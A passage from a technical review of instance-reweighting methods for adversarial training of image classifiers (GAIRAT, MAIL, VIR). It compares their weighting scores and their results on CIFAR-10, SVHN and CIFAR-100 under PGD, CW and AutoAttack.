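where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes. Take two images that the network classifies correctly with $p_a = 0.7$ and $p_b = 0.3$. MART gives both a weight of 0.3. If the output changes four times as fast around one of them, its guaranteed distance is only a quarter as large, and PGD might break it in one step and the other in four. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) makes a similar complaint about scores that evaluate the network only at the original input and ignore how stable it is nearby.

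But $\kappa \times \alpha$ can measure distance only for the first few steps. With $\alpha = 2/255$ and a radius of 8/255, an attack that starts at the clean image and keeps its direction reaches the edge of the ball in four steps. After that, it can make progress only by changing the direction in which it moves some pixels, so a count of 10 can't mean a distance of 20/255. Above about four, κ mostly measures how long the search takes.

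The paper supports the link between κ and distance with plots from an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The plots use 1,000 training images from each CIFAR-10 class, with each image's ten logits projected onto two dimensions and its point coloured by κ. Images with low κ generally lie near the border between the two classes in the plot, and cats overlap with dogs more than with ships. Because the plots measure distance between the network's outputs, they show that κ is related to the clean prediction, which MART already uses. They don't test whether κ adds any information about distance in pixel space.

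### From the count to a weight

GAIRAT turns κ into a weight with

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}.$$

With $K = 10$ and $\lambda = 0$, the weight is close to 1 for κ up to 3, exactly 0.5 at κ = 5 and below 0.02 from κ = 7. Lowering $\lambda$ to −1 moves the midpoint to κ = 4. The weight therefore changes most around the midpoint, where κ has largely stopped measuring distance. As $\lambda \to +\infty$, the hyperbolic tangent approaches 1 for every κ, so all the weights become equal and GAIRAT becomes ordinary adversarial training. GAIRAT's released code uses this setting to run the baseline.

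The program then divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch, so an image's influence depends on the other images in the batch. As an extreme example, an image with κ = 5 in a batch of 128 receives about 99% of the total weight if the other 127 images have κ = 10, but only about half of an equal share if they have κ = 0.

GAIRAT gives large weights to all images that the network misclassifies without any attack. The paper notes that one could instead discard those far on the wrong side of the boundary as outliers and emphasize only those close to it. The count κ could not separate these two groups anyway, since it can be 0 for both a near miss and a mislabelled photograph. Giving mislabelled images large weights exposes GAIRAT to the problem that AdaBoost has with noisy labels.

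GAIRAT keeps all weights equal during a burn-in period, because the step count means little until the network has learned a reasonable boundary. The burn-in lasted 30 of 100 epochs for ResNet-18 and 60 of 120 for WRN-32-10. In both cases, unequal weighting began at the first cut in the learning rate, which is also when robust overfitting usually begins.

The GAIRAT paper's appendices test other weighting functions and settings on ResNet-18, measuring robustness with PGD-20. One alternative function is a straight line, $1 - \kappa/(K+1)$, whose largest weight is only 11 times its smallest. Another is the sigmoid $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ applied to $u = \lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)$. The main formula is a steeper version of this sigmoid, with its input doubled, since $(1+\tanh u)/2 = \sigma(2u)$. Of the three, the main formula gave the highest robust accuracy, with a similar loss of natural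 accuracy. A smaller $\lambda$ or a shorter burn-in also raised robust accuracy and lowered natural accuracy, while a long burn-in gave a slight gain in robustness with no loss of natural accuracy. Steeper weights applied for longer thus did better under PGD-20, but PGD-20 is the same kind of attack as the one used in training.

### Combinations with FAT, TRADES and MART

Any method that runs PGD can use the count to weight its examples. GAIR-FAT, which combines GAIRAT with friendly adversarial training (FAT), counts the steps up to the first misclassification. The weights helped when, late in training, the attack continued for up to six steps past that point. With fewer extra steps, FAT did not overfit, and the weights neither helped nor harmed. This suggests that much of their effect in FAT comes from reducing robust overfitting.

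In GAIR-TRADES, the attack raises the KL divergence between the clean and adversarial predictions, so κ counts the steps of a different attack. The weight multiplies the cross-entropy on the clean image, not the KL term. According to the paper, this is because the attack uses no labels, so the supervision has to come from the clean image. MART instead weights the KL term and leaves its cross-entropy term unweighted.

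On WRN-34-10, GAIR-TRADES raised natural accuracy from 84.9% to 87.0% and accuracy under PGD-20 from 56.4% to 63.3%, both at the best checkpoint. The paper also used PGD+, a stronger attack with five random starts of 40 steps each. Under PGD+, accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 56.8%, a gain almost two thirds smaller than under PGD-20.

GAIR-MART applies the weight to the ordinary cross-entropy inside MART's boosted loss and leaves the margin and KL terms unchanged. GAIR-MART was more robust than MART under PGD-20. The paper also tried replacing MART's factor $1 - p_y(x)$ on the KL term with GAIRAT's weight, which had little effect. For that term, weighting by the number of attack steps was apparently no better than weighting by the model's confidence on the clean input.

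The paper's only AutoAttack result comes from another combination, GAIR-RST, which uses 500,000 extra images labelled by another network. It reached 59.64%, compared with 59.53% for the method it modified. This is a poor test of unequal weights, because GAIR-RST gives every image the same total weight. It trains on two adversarial versions of each image, one from PGD and one from CW, and weights their KL terms by $w$ and $1 - w$. The count only determines how the weight is split between the two attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) soon disputed the result, using a PGD attack that rescales the logits.

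### The evidence under PGD

The main results are for CIFAR-10 with WRN-32-10, $\lambda = 0$ and no extra data. Each figure is the median of five runs.

| Training method | Natural, best | PGD-20, best | PGD+, best | PGD-20, last | PGD+, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.92% | 51.96% | 51.28% | 46.73% | 46.08% |
| GAIRAT | 85.75% | 57.81% | 55.61% | 53.76% | 50.32% |
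| GAIR-FAT | 88.59% | 56.21% | 53.50% | 50.64% | 47.51% |

At the best checkpoint, GAIRAT gained 5.9 points under PGD-20 and lost 1.2 points of natural accuracy. GAIR-FAT beat standard training on both measures. Early stopping alone can't explain these gains, because the baseline used it too.

This table weakens the claim that GAIRAT reduces robust overfitting. Between the best and last checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-20 fell by 5.2 points for standard training and 4.1 for GAIRAT. Under PGD+, it fell by 5.2 and 5.3 points respectively, so GAIRAT showed no reduction. The paper found less overfitting on SVHN, on two other networks and under several learning-rate schedules, but it used PGD-20 for all of these measurements.

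It also attacked the WRN-32-10 models with between 10 and 100 PGD steps and found that accuracy levelled off. This shows that extra steps of the same attack from one starting point don't help much, but an attack with a different loss might still find more failures.

The GAIRAT paper attributes robust overfitting to the growing majority of training images that withstand the attack, which it calls "guarded", as opposed to "attackable". *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested this explanation without reweighting any images. Jingfeng Zhang, GAIRAT's first author, was also a joint first author of that paper. Attackable images again became scarce just as robust test accuracy began to fall. To replace them, the researchers averaged pairs of attackable images, along with their labels. About 90% of the resulting images were attackable throughout training.

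With ResNet-18, this raised accuracy at the last checkpoint from 45.5% to 52.1% under PGD-20, and from 43.3% to 45.6% under AutoAttack. At the best checkpoint, the AutoAttack gain was only 0.7 points, so a shortage of attackable images may contribute to overfitting. But averaging images is also a form of data augmentation, so the benefit may not come from the attackable images specifically.

### Attacks other than PGD

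The GAIRAT paper concedes in its conclusion that the method defends well against PGD but "cannot perform equally well on all existing attacks". It reports in an appendix that the CW attack lowers GAIRAT's accuracy on ResNet-18 to around 40%, about the same as the baseline's. The paper attributes the drop to a mismatch between the training and test attacks, and argues that no one should expect training against one attack to stop all others.

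A mismatch between the training and test attacks doesn't fully explain GAIRAT's drop in accuracy, because standard adversarial training also uses only PGD and doesn't suffer the same drop. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on WRN-32-10. At the best checkpoint, GAIRAT had 56.7% accuracy under PGD-20, the type of attack used in training, compared with 53.7% for standard adversarial training. Under the other two attacks GAIRAT was about nine points behind, with 44.6% compared with 53.7% under CW, and 42.3% compared with 51.0% under AutoAttack.

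Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, tried removing the mismatch by training GAIRAT with CW instead of PGD. Its accuracy under CW still showed the same decrease.

Their own explanation is that an image can be safe from one attack and vulnerable to another. They ranked all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by vulnerability to PGD and again by vulnerability to CW, and the 10,000 most vulnerable images were not the same in the two rankings. GAIRAT had given about four-fifths of the training images weights below 0.2, so an image that resists PGD but not CW may contribute very little to training. This could explain much of why the version trained with PGD failed, but not why the version trained with CW did.

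### Problems with measuring distance in steps

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, blamed the step count itself, which they called "least PGD steps", and made three objections to it.

With $K = 10$, the count has only 11 possible values, so many images with different degrees of vulnerability share the same weight. The weight function is also steep in the middle, so one step more or less can change an image's weight a great deal. With $\lambda = 0$, the weight drops from 0.50 at κ = 5 to 0.12 at κ = 6.

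κ also depends on the path the attack takes. Wang, Liu and colleagues show an image that the model still classified correctly after 50 steps of ordinary PGD, giving it a κ of 50, the safest possible score. The loss had almost stopped rising by step 14, so the later steps did little. They then attacked the image with a modified PGD that uses momentum and a line search. Momentum carries part of each movement into the next step, and the line search tries a range of step sizes and keeps the one that raises the loss most. With this attack, the model misclassified the image at step 15.

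The example shows that κ can be badly wrong, but one image isn't enough to tell how often. In actual training with $K = 10$, both attacks would have stopped before the 15th step and given the image κ = 10, so a better attack would not have corrected its weight. The modified attack also can't simply replace PGD in GAIRAT, as Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because its steps differ in length and its count would still depend on the path.

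The remaining objection is that images with the maximum count of 10 should be the safest, but Wang, Liu and colleagues found some vulnerable ones among them on CIFAR-10. GAIRAT creates some of these cases because it never checks the result of the final step. When that step succeeds, the network trains on an adversarial example that it currently misclassifies, but GAIRAT gives that example the smallest possible weight, about 0.00005 before normalization when $\lambda = 0$. The proportion of vulnerable images at the maximum looked small, but the researchers argue that neglecting them is enough to cause problems under CW.

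They also compared κ with their alternative score, the probability margin. Images with κ = 7 and κ = 9 had similar margins, and images with the same κ often had very different ones. They took this as evidence that κ is unstable, but it could equally mean that the margin misses something, since neither score directly measures distance to the decision boundary. Holtz and colleagues agree that κ depends heavily on PGD's path, but add that differences between class probabilities may not match the true distance either. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also criticizes weighted methods in general for relying on indirect approximations of that distance.

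Measurement error in κ also does not easily explain the results, because noise should make the weights help less under every attack. GAIRAT does better than equal weights under PGD but much worse under CW, which suggests that its weights favour robustness to PGD in particular. Despite these objections, *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (2023) used κ to weight examples when several participants train a shared model without pooling their data.

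## Weighting by the gap between class probabilities (MAIL)

Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed replacing GAIRAT's step count with a difference between two class probabilities, which they called the probabilistic margin. Their scheme is called margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL).

### Three versions of the margin

The probability margin of an input is

$$\mathrm{PM}(x) = p_y(x) - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x).$$

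The margin lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when the network classifies the input correctly, zero when the true class ties with another for the highest probability, and negative when the network is wrong. MAIL gives small weights to inputs with large positive margins, larger weights to those with margins just above zero, and the largest weights to those with negative margins.

Wang, Liu and colleagues define three scores of this kind:

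- the clean margin, $\mathrm{PM}(x)$;
- the adversarial margin, $\mathrm{PM}(x')$, computed on the input that the attack returns;
- the drop in true-class probability, $p_y(x) - p_y(x^{(\kappa)})$, where $x^{(\kappa)}$ is the input after the κ attack steps that GAIRAT counts.

The drop is meant to be a continuous counterpart of κ. If the true class loses little probability before the network makes a mistake, the image was close to the boundary. The drop still depends on κ, and therefore on the attack's path, although the paper describes it as path-independent. It is also misleading for images that withstand the whole attack. An image whose true-class probability falls only from 0.95 to 0.92 is very safe, yet it has the same drop as one that the network misclassifies after a fall from 0.45 to 0.42. The paper leaves this score out of its main experiments, on the grounds that its range differs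 from the clean margin's but its meaning is much the same.

The adversarial margin depends on where the attack ends, not on how many steps it took. Computing it needs no extra forward pass, because training already runs the network on $x'$. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used it before MAIL in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, where they multiplied each adversarial loss by $e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{PM}(x')}$. They were concerned with attackers who prefer to attack vulnerable images. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, their weights raised accuracy under such attacks from 19.78% to 23.62%, but accuracy under ordinary attacks rose only from 53.38% to 54.10%.

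### What the second-highest class adds

In this invented example with ten classes, two images have the same true-class probability before the attack and the same one after it:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| True class, clean | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Most probable wrong class, clean | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Clean margin | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| True class, under attack | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Most probable wrong class, under attack | 0.55 | 0.25 |
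| Adversarial margin | −0.25 | 0.05 |

MART gives both images a weight of 0.55, but their margins differ. The margin reflects how much probability must move from the true class to its closest rival to change the prediction. Image A needs a shift of just over 0.025, while image B needs more than 0.175.

The most likely wrong class affects the margin less as clean confidence rises. At a clean confidence of 0.45, the margin can be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.39, depending on how the other nine classes share the remaining probability. At 0.90, it can only be between 0.80 and 0.89. Clean confidence and the margin therefore differ mostly on hard images.

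For a correctly classified image, the clean margin is the numerator of the distance bound that Holtz and colleagues use, but, like clean confidence, it omits the denominator. They also found that the second-highest class on the clean image is often not the class the attack reaches, especially in more robust networks. The adversarial margin avoids this second problem because it uses whichever wrong class scores highest after the attack.

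BiLAW computes the margin between the true class's probability and that of each other class. A small extra network, trained to reduce the adversarial loss on held-out images, turns these margins into a weight. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, BiLAW was more accurate than MAIL on a small convolutional network (45.3% against 40.6%) but less accurate on WRN-32-10 (51.4% against 52.0%). BiLAW differs from MAIL in both the score and the weight function, so these results don't show whether the extra margins help.

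### From the margin to a weight

MAIL computes a raw weight with a sigmoid and then normalizes it over the $M$ images in the batch:

$$w_i = \sigma\big(-\gamma(\mathrm{PM}_i - \beta)\big), \qquad \omega_i = \frac{M\,w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j}.$$

The slope $\gamma$ controls how quickly the weight falls as the margin grows, and the offset $\beta$ is the margin at which $w_i$ equals 0.5. All weights stay at 1 for a burn-in period of 74 epochs, until the first cut in the learning rate. The weight can then multiply different parts of the loss:

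- MAIL-AT weights the whole adversarial cross-entropy, $-\omega \log p_y(x')$.
- MAIL-TRADES weights only the KL term, $-\log p_y(x) + 5\,\omega\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x')\,\|\,p(x))$.
- MAIL-MART weights the boosted cross-entropy and keeps MART's own factor on the KL term, $\omega\,\mathrm{BCE}(p(x'), y) + 6\,(1-p_y(x))\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x')\,\|\,p(x))$.

MAIL-TRADES thus does the opposite of GAIR-TRADES, which weights the clean cross-entropy and leaves the KL term alone.

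MAIL-AT uses a slope of 10 and an offset of −0.5, as does Wang, Liu and colleagues' released code. The other two versions use a slope of 2 and an offset of 0. With adversarial margins, image A above gets about 19 times the weight of image B in MAIL-AT, but only 1.3 times in MAIL-TRADES. For correctly classified inputs, MAIL-AT's raw weight is within 1% of being proportional to $e^{-10\,\mathrm{PM}}$, which is Zeng and colleagues' formula with $\alpha = 10$. The two formulas differ mainly for badly misclassified inputs, where MAIL-AT's sigmoid levels off.

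### Clean margin, adversarial margin and step count

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested three scores with each training loss, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The figures are averages of five runs.

| Training loss | Score | Natural | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial cross-entropy | κ | 82.26% | 54.14% | 36.32% |
| | Clean margin | 82.50% | 55.00% | 44.25% |
| | Adversarial margin | 83.15% | 55.25% | 44.10% |
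| MART | κ | 84.45% | 53.16% | 46.00% |
| | Clean margin | 83.75% | 53.63% | 46.70% |
| | Adversarial margin | 84.12% | 53.65% | 47.20% |
| TRADES | κ | 78.52% | 51.67% | 44.40% |
| | Clean margin | 82.71% | 52.37% | 49.52% |
| | Adversarial margin | 80.49% | 53.67% | 50.60% |

Scoring only the clean image reduces robust accuracy only slightly. Under AutoAttack, the adversarial margin was no better than the clean margin with plain adversarial training, half a point better with MART, and 1.1 points better with TRADES. With TRADES, the clean margin gave 2.2 points more natural accuracy. Even a one-point difference may not be reliable, because the same schemes get somewhat different results in the paper's separate comparison with other methods. GAIRAT's accuracy under AutoAttack is 33.35% there instead of 36.32%, and MAIL-TRADES has 81.84% natural accuracy instead of 80.49%.

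The similar results for clean and adversarial margins cast some doubt on GAIRAT's claim of a blocking effect, in which losses on adversarial examples no longer separate important images from unimportant ones. The adversarial margin is computed from the same probabilities as the adversarial loss, and Zeng and colleagues point out that larger losses lead to larger weights under their formula. If the attack had erased the differences between important and unimportant images, the clean margin should have done clearly better.

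Replacing κ with the clean margin made a much larger difference, with gains under AutoAttack of 7.9 points for plain adversarial training and 5.1 for TRADES. Some of this improvement may come from other differences between the methods. The κ versions use GAIRAT's weight function and settings, and the paper equates them with GAIR-MART and GAIR-TRADES, which apply the weight to different loss terms. The comparison between the two margins is cleaner because they share the same weight function and loss terms.

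### Results against equal weights

A score that works better than κ doesn't necessarily work better than equal weights. Each cell in the table below gives the accuracy with equal weights, then with MAIL using the adversarial margin. All figures are from Wang, Liu and colleagues, and the network is ResNet-18 except where stated.

| Dataset | Training loss | Natural | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
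| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial cross-entropy | 84.86 → 84.52% | 48.91 → 55.25% | 44.90 → 44.22% |
| | TRADES | 84.00 → 81.84% | 52.66 → 53.68% | 48.10 → 50.60% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | Adversarial cross-entropy | 87.80 → 84.83% | 49.43 → 58.86% | 48.46 → 47.10% |
| | TRADES | 86.36 → 84.00% | 54.88 → 57.40% | 53.40 → 53.90% |
| SVHN | Adversarial cross-entropy | 93.55 → 93.68% | 54.76 → 65.54% | 46.58 → 41.12% |
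| | TRADES | 93.65 → 89.68% | 55.12 → 58.40% | 45.74 → 49.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial cross-entropy | 60.13 → 60.74% | 28.69 → 27.62% | 24.76 → 22.44% |
| | TRADES | 60.73 → 60.13% | 29.83 → 30.28% | 24.90 → 24.80% |

MAIL-AT gained between six and eleven points under PGD on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but scored below its unweighted baseline under AutoAttack in all four settings. The drop on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 is about the size of the variation between runs, while the drop on SVHN is more than five points.

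On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, MAIL-AT kept a lead of 5.5 points under APGD, the part of AutoAttack that, like PGD, maximizes the cross-entropy. Under CW, it fell 2.7 points behind. These results suggest that the weights made the network harder to attack through the loss it trained on, but easier to attack through the difference between logits.

MAIL-TRADES was more successful. It gained 2.5 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 3.4 on SVHN, though only half a point with the larger network and nothing on CIFAR-100. Its natural accuracy fell in every case, by almost four points on SVHN.

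TRADES has a constant that can be raised to increase robustness at the expense of natural accuracy. With equal weights on CIFAR-100 and WRN-32-10, Holtz and colleagues found that raising it from 1 to 6 reduced natural accuracy from 62.4% to 56.5% and increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 22.2% to 26.9%. This is a gain of 0.8 points of robust accuracy for each point of natural accuracy lost. MAIL-TRADES gained about 1.2 points per point lost on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, 0.8 on SVHN and 0.2 on CIFAR-10 with the larger network.

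MAIL's weights probably strengthen the KL penalty too, even though they average 1. They are larger for images with low adversarial margins. These include the images whose predictions change most under attack, which have the largest KL terms. A fair test would compare MAIL-TRADES with unweighted TRADES at the same natural accuracy.

### Why the training loss matters

MAIL-TRADES differs from MAIL-AT in two ways that could explain its better results. Its weights are much more even, and they don't apply to the clean cross-entropy, so every clean image still contributes fully to learning the correct labels. In MAIL-AT, an image with a very small weight hardly contributes to training.

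MAIL-MART helps to separate these explanations because it has the same slope and offset as MAIL-TRADES but weights a loss that contains the label. It reached 47.20% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.40% for MART without MAIL's weights, while accuracy under PGD-100 barely changed. The same mild weight function accompanied a drop of 1.2 points when applied to a label term and a gain of 2.5 points when applied to a KL term. The two losses also differ in other ways, but this suggests that which term is weighted matters at least as much as how unequal the weights are.

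The choice of training attack also had a much larger effect on MAIL-AT than on MAIL-TRADES. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained both on CIFAR-10 with examples from PGD, CW and the KL attack that TRADES uses. For MAIL-TRADES, accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 49.9% and 50.6%. For MAIL-AT, it was 44.22% with PGD examples, 37.20% with CW examples and 32.10% with KL examples. The MAIL-AT model trained on CW examples had 65.55% accuracy under PGD-100, 28 points higher than under AutoAttack. A gap that large suggests that PGD-100 failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

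### Later tests of MAIL

Three other groups compared MAIL against equal weighting. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) averaged three runs for each method. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported both the best and the last checkpoint. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, at the best checkpoint for these two papers.

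| Test | Network | Equal weights | MAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues | Small convolutional network | 42.9% | 40.6% |
| Holtz and colleagues | WRN-32-10 | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| Kanai and colleagues | ResNet-18 variant | 48.0% | 39.6% |
| Kanai and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 51.9% | 43.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 46.33% | 45.16% |
| Liu and colleagues | WRN-32-10 | 47.78% | 47.26% |

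MAIL did worse than equal weights in five of the six comparisons. The exception was a test on only 1,000 images, where each figure has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. Kanai and colleagues found the largest losses, as well as losses of 4.4 points on SVHN and 7.0 on CIFAR-100. The small losses that Liu and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 are closer to the original paper's results, possibly because they trained with the same weight decay and initial learning rate.

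Two of their results are more favourable to MAIL. On SVHN, it beat equal weights by 3.2 points under AutoAttack but trailed them by 1.5 points under PGD-20, the reverse of the original result for MAIL-AT. At the last checkpoint, MAIL with ResNet-18 was 1.3 to 2.6 points ahead under AutoAttack on all three datasets, so it may reduce robust overfitting even where it doesn't improve the best network.

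The 2026 comparison by Wang, Ye and colleagues still includes MAIL, but its figures for the method match those in the 2021 paper and in Kanai and colleagues' tests, so it isn't further evidence.

### Probability margins and logit margins

A margin can also be the difference between logits, $z_y - \max_{k \ne y} z_k$. It has the same sign as the probability margin but is unbounded. Two images with probability margins of 0.97 and 0.997 are almost tied on that measure, but their logit margins may be about 4.6 and 6.9.

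Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that probabilities are better than logits for scoring because they put all classes on the same scale, whereas typical logit margins can differ greatly between classes. They tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. Probability margins gave 81.84% natural accuracy and 50.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 80.44% and 49.20% for logit margins. Accuracy under PGD-100 was almost the same, at 53.68% for probability margins and 53.58% for logit margins.

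The advantage of probability margins may come from milder weights rather than comparable scales. With a slope of 2 and an offset of 0, probability margins can make one image's raw weight at most 7.4 times another's. With the same settings, logit margins of −1 and 4 would give raw weights that differ by a factor of about 2,600. The paper doesn't mention a separate slope for logit margins, so the test may have compared mild weights with extreme ones.

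Logit margins also help explain why weighted cross-entropy gains so little. Kanai and colleagues measured them on adversarial training examples and found that they cluster near zero in networks trained with GAIRAT or MAIL. The margins on easy images were much smaller than under standard adversarial training, and those on hard images were no larger.

They analysed a simplified case in which gradient descent moves an image's logits directly. After a long training time $t$ with weight $w$ and $K$ classes, cross-entropy gives a logit margin of roughly $\log(Kwt)$. Raising or lowering the weight tenfold has the same effect as changing the training time by that factor, and shifts the margin by only about 2.3. Real images share one set of parameters, so the formula can't predict their actual margins, but it shows how slowly margins grow with the weight.

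Their alternative, SOVR, uses the logit margin to choose a loss instead of a weight. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18 variant, the 40% of each batch with the smallest logit margins get the one-vs-the-rest loss,

$$-z_y + \sum_k \log(1 + e^{z_k}),$$

which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. In the simplified case, this loss eventually produces margins twice as large as cross-entropy does, whatever the weights. SOVR reached 49.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.0% for standard adversarial training and 39.6% for MAIL. Applying the new loss to every image gave lower accuracy than applying it to the hard ones alone, so singling out hard images was useful here even though weighting them was not.

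## An exponential score of clean confidence (VIR)

Vulnerability-aware instance reweighting (VIR) uses clean confidence, as MART does, but with a much steeper function. The weight also depends on how far the attack changes the network's prediction. Fakorede and colleagues designed VIR because GAIRAT and MAIL did poorly under attacks stronger than PGD, and because adversarial training protects some classes far less than others.

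### Unequal harm to classes

The second complaint comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*. They trained two copies of a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10, one on clean images and one with PGD adversarial training, and compared their accuracy on each class. These are the two hardest and the two easiest classes for the first network:

| Class | Clean images, ordinary training | Clean images, adversarial training | PGD, adversarial training |
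|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so a shortage of cat photographs can't be the reason. Xu and colleagues found similar gaps on SVHN, with a larger network and with another type of perturbation. *GF-Score* (2026), which presents a method for measuring such gaps, credits Benz and colleagues with documenting them first.

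PGD fooled the ordinary network on every image, so adversarial training made all four classes more robust. But cats gained only 17 points of accuracy under attack and lost 24 points of clean accuracy, while cars gained 66 and lost 4.

Fakorede and colleagues describe the harm as a drop from 89% to 17% for cats and from 96% to 59% for ships. These drops, of 72 and 37 points, compare the clean accuracy of one network with the robust accuracy of the other. Within the adversarially trained network, accuracy drops 48 points for cats and 34 for ships, so cats still do worse, but by a much smaller margin.

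### The two-Gaussian argument

Xu and colleagues used a simple model to argue that adversarial training widens the gaps between classes not only because it lowers average accuracy. The model has two equally common classes, whose points follow Gaussian distributions centred at $+\eta$ and $-\eta$ in every coordinate. The points of the hard class spread $K$ times as widely as those of the easy class, and the classifier must be linear.

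The best classifier for clean inputs misclassifies more points from the hard class. An attacker with radius $\epsilon$ can move every point a distance $\epsilon$ towards the boundary. The best robust classifier is therefore the one that would be best for clean inputs if both centres were $\epsilon$ closer to zero. Moving the centres closer together shifts the boundary towards the hard class.

In an invented one-dimensional case, the easy class has its centre at −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the hard class has its centre at 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. The formulas of Xu and colleagues then give these errors on clean inputs:

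| Classifier | Boundary | Easy class | Hard class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean inputs | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Best under attack | −0.08 | 2.8% | 14.9% | 8.8% |

The average error hardly changes, but the gap between the classes grows from 7 points to 12. In this model at least, adversarial training reduces error on the easy class by increasing it on the hard one.

Fakorede and colleagues then conclude that, because the classifier is right less often on the hard class, the probability it gives an input's true class can measure how vulnerable that input is. This does not follow, because the probability in their proof is the share of a whole class that the classifier gets right, whereas VIR requires a number for a single image.

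In the example above, a point of the hard class at 4 lies 4.1 from the robust boundary, while a point of the easy class at −0.5 lies only 0.4 from it, so the point from the hard class is much safer. A linear classifier with logistic outputs would give the safer point a higher probability, but only because its output changes at the same rate everywhere. A deep network's output can change quickly around one image and slowly around another, as in the distance bound that Holtz and colleagues use. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether clean confidence is a good score for weighting.

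### Building the weight

VIR's weight combines two scores and a constant:

$$w = S_v \cdot S_d + \beta, \qquad S_v = \alpha\, e^{-\gamma\, p_y(x)}, \qquad S_d = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

$S_v$ grows as clean confidence falls, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly. $S_d$ is the divergence between the clean and adversarial predictions. Fakorede and colleagues reason that an attack destroys more of the useful features in some images than in others, and that clean confidence does not measure this difference. The constant $\beta$ is a lower limit that keeps easy images from losing all their influence.

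VIR-AT multiplies the adversarial cross-entropy by this weight, and VIR-TRADES multiplies the KL term of TRADES:

$$w\,\big(-\log p_y(x')\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log p_y(x) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\, w \,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

VIR-AT uses $\alpha = 7$, $\gamma = 10$ and $\beta = 0.007$, while VIR-TRADES uses $\alpha = 8$, $\gamma = 3$ and $\beta = 1.6$. The next table applies both versions to three invented images from a three-class problem, with the true class listed first. The easy and hard images come from the MART example.

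| | Easy | Uncertain | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prediction | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Prediction under attack | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.70, 0.25 |
| $S_d$ | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| $S_v$ in VIR-AT | 0.0009 | 0.047 | 2.6 |
| Weight in VIR-AT | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| $S_v$ in VIR-TRADES | 0.54 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| Weight in VIR-TRADES | 1.73 | 2.02 | 1.79 |

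In VIR-AT, $S_v$ alone would give the hard image about 3,000 times the weight of the easy one, but the full weight reduces this to about 12 times. The reduction comes partly from $\beta$ and partly from $S_d$, because the attack hardly changes a prediction that was already wrong. In VIR-TRADES, the uncertain image gets the largest weight, and the other two are nearly equal. VIR can thus give more weight to images that the attack pushes across a boundary than to images that the network misclassifies even without the attack. In MART and GAIRAT, by contrast, the weight never falls as an image gets harder by the method's own score.

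The product $S_v \cdot S_d$ looks like MART's penalty, which also multiplies a function of clean confidence by a KL divergence. But MART reduces that product during training, while VIR passes no gradient through the divergence. In VIR-TRADES, the same divergence appears both in the weight and in the loss. If we also treat $S_v$ as a constant, the gradient of the weighted term, leaving out $1/\lambda$, is

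$$(\beta + S_v\,\mathrm{KL})\,\nabla \mathrm{KL} \;=\; \nabla\Big(\beta\,\mathrm{KL} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,S_v\,\mathrm{KL}^2\Big).$$

VIR-TRADES therefore acts like TRADES with an added squared penalty, which is largest for the images whose predictions change most. Fakorede and colleagues explicitly rule out a gradient through $S_d$ but not through $S_v$. If one did flow through $S_v$, each update would also raise clean confidence, as in MART.

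### The training procedure

Each update in VIR-AT follows this sequence:

1. Add a very small amount of Gaussian noise to each clean image in a batch of 128, then run ten PGD steps of size 2/255.
2. Compute $S_v$ from the clean prediction and $S_d$ from the clean and adversarial predictions.
3. Set the weight to $S_v \cdot S_d + \beta$, or to 1 if the epoch is earlier than 76.
4. Multiply each adversarial loss by its weight, add up the results and update the network.

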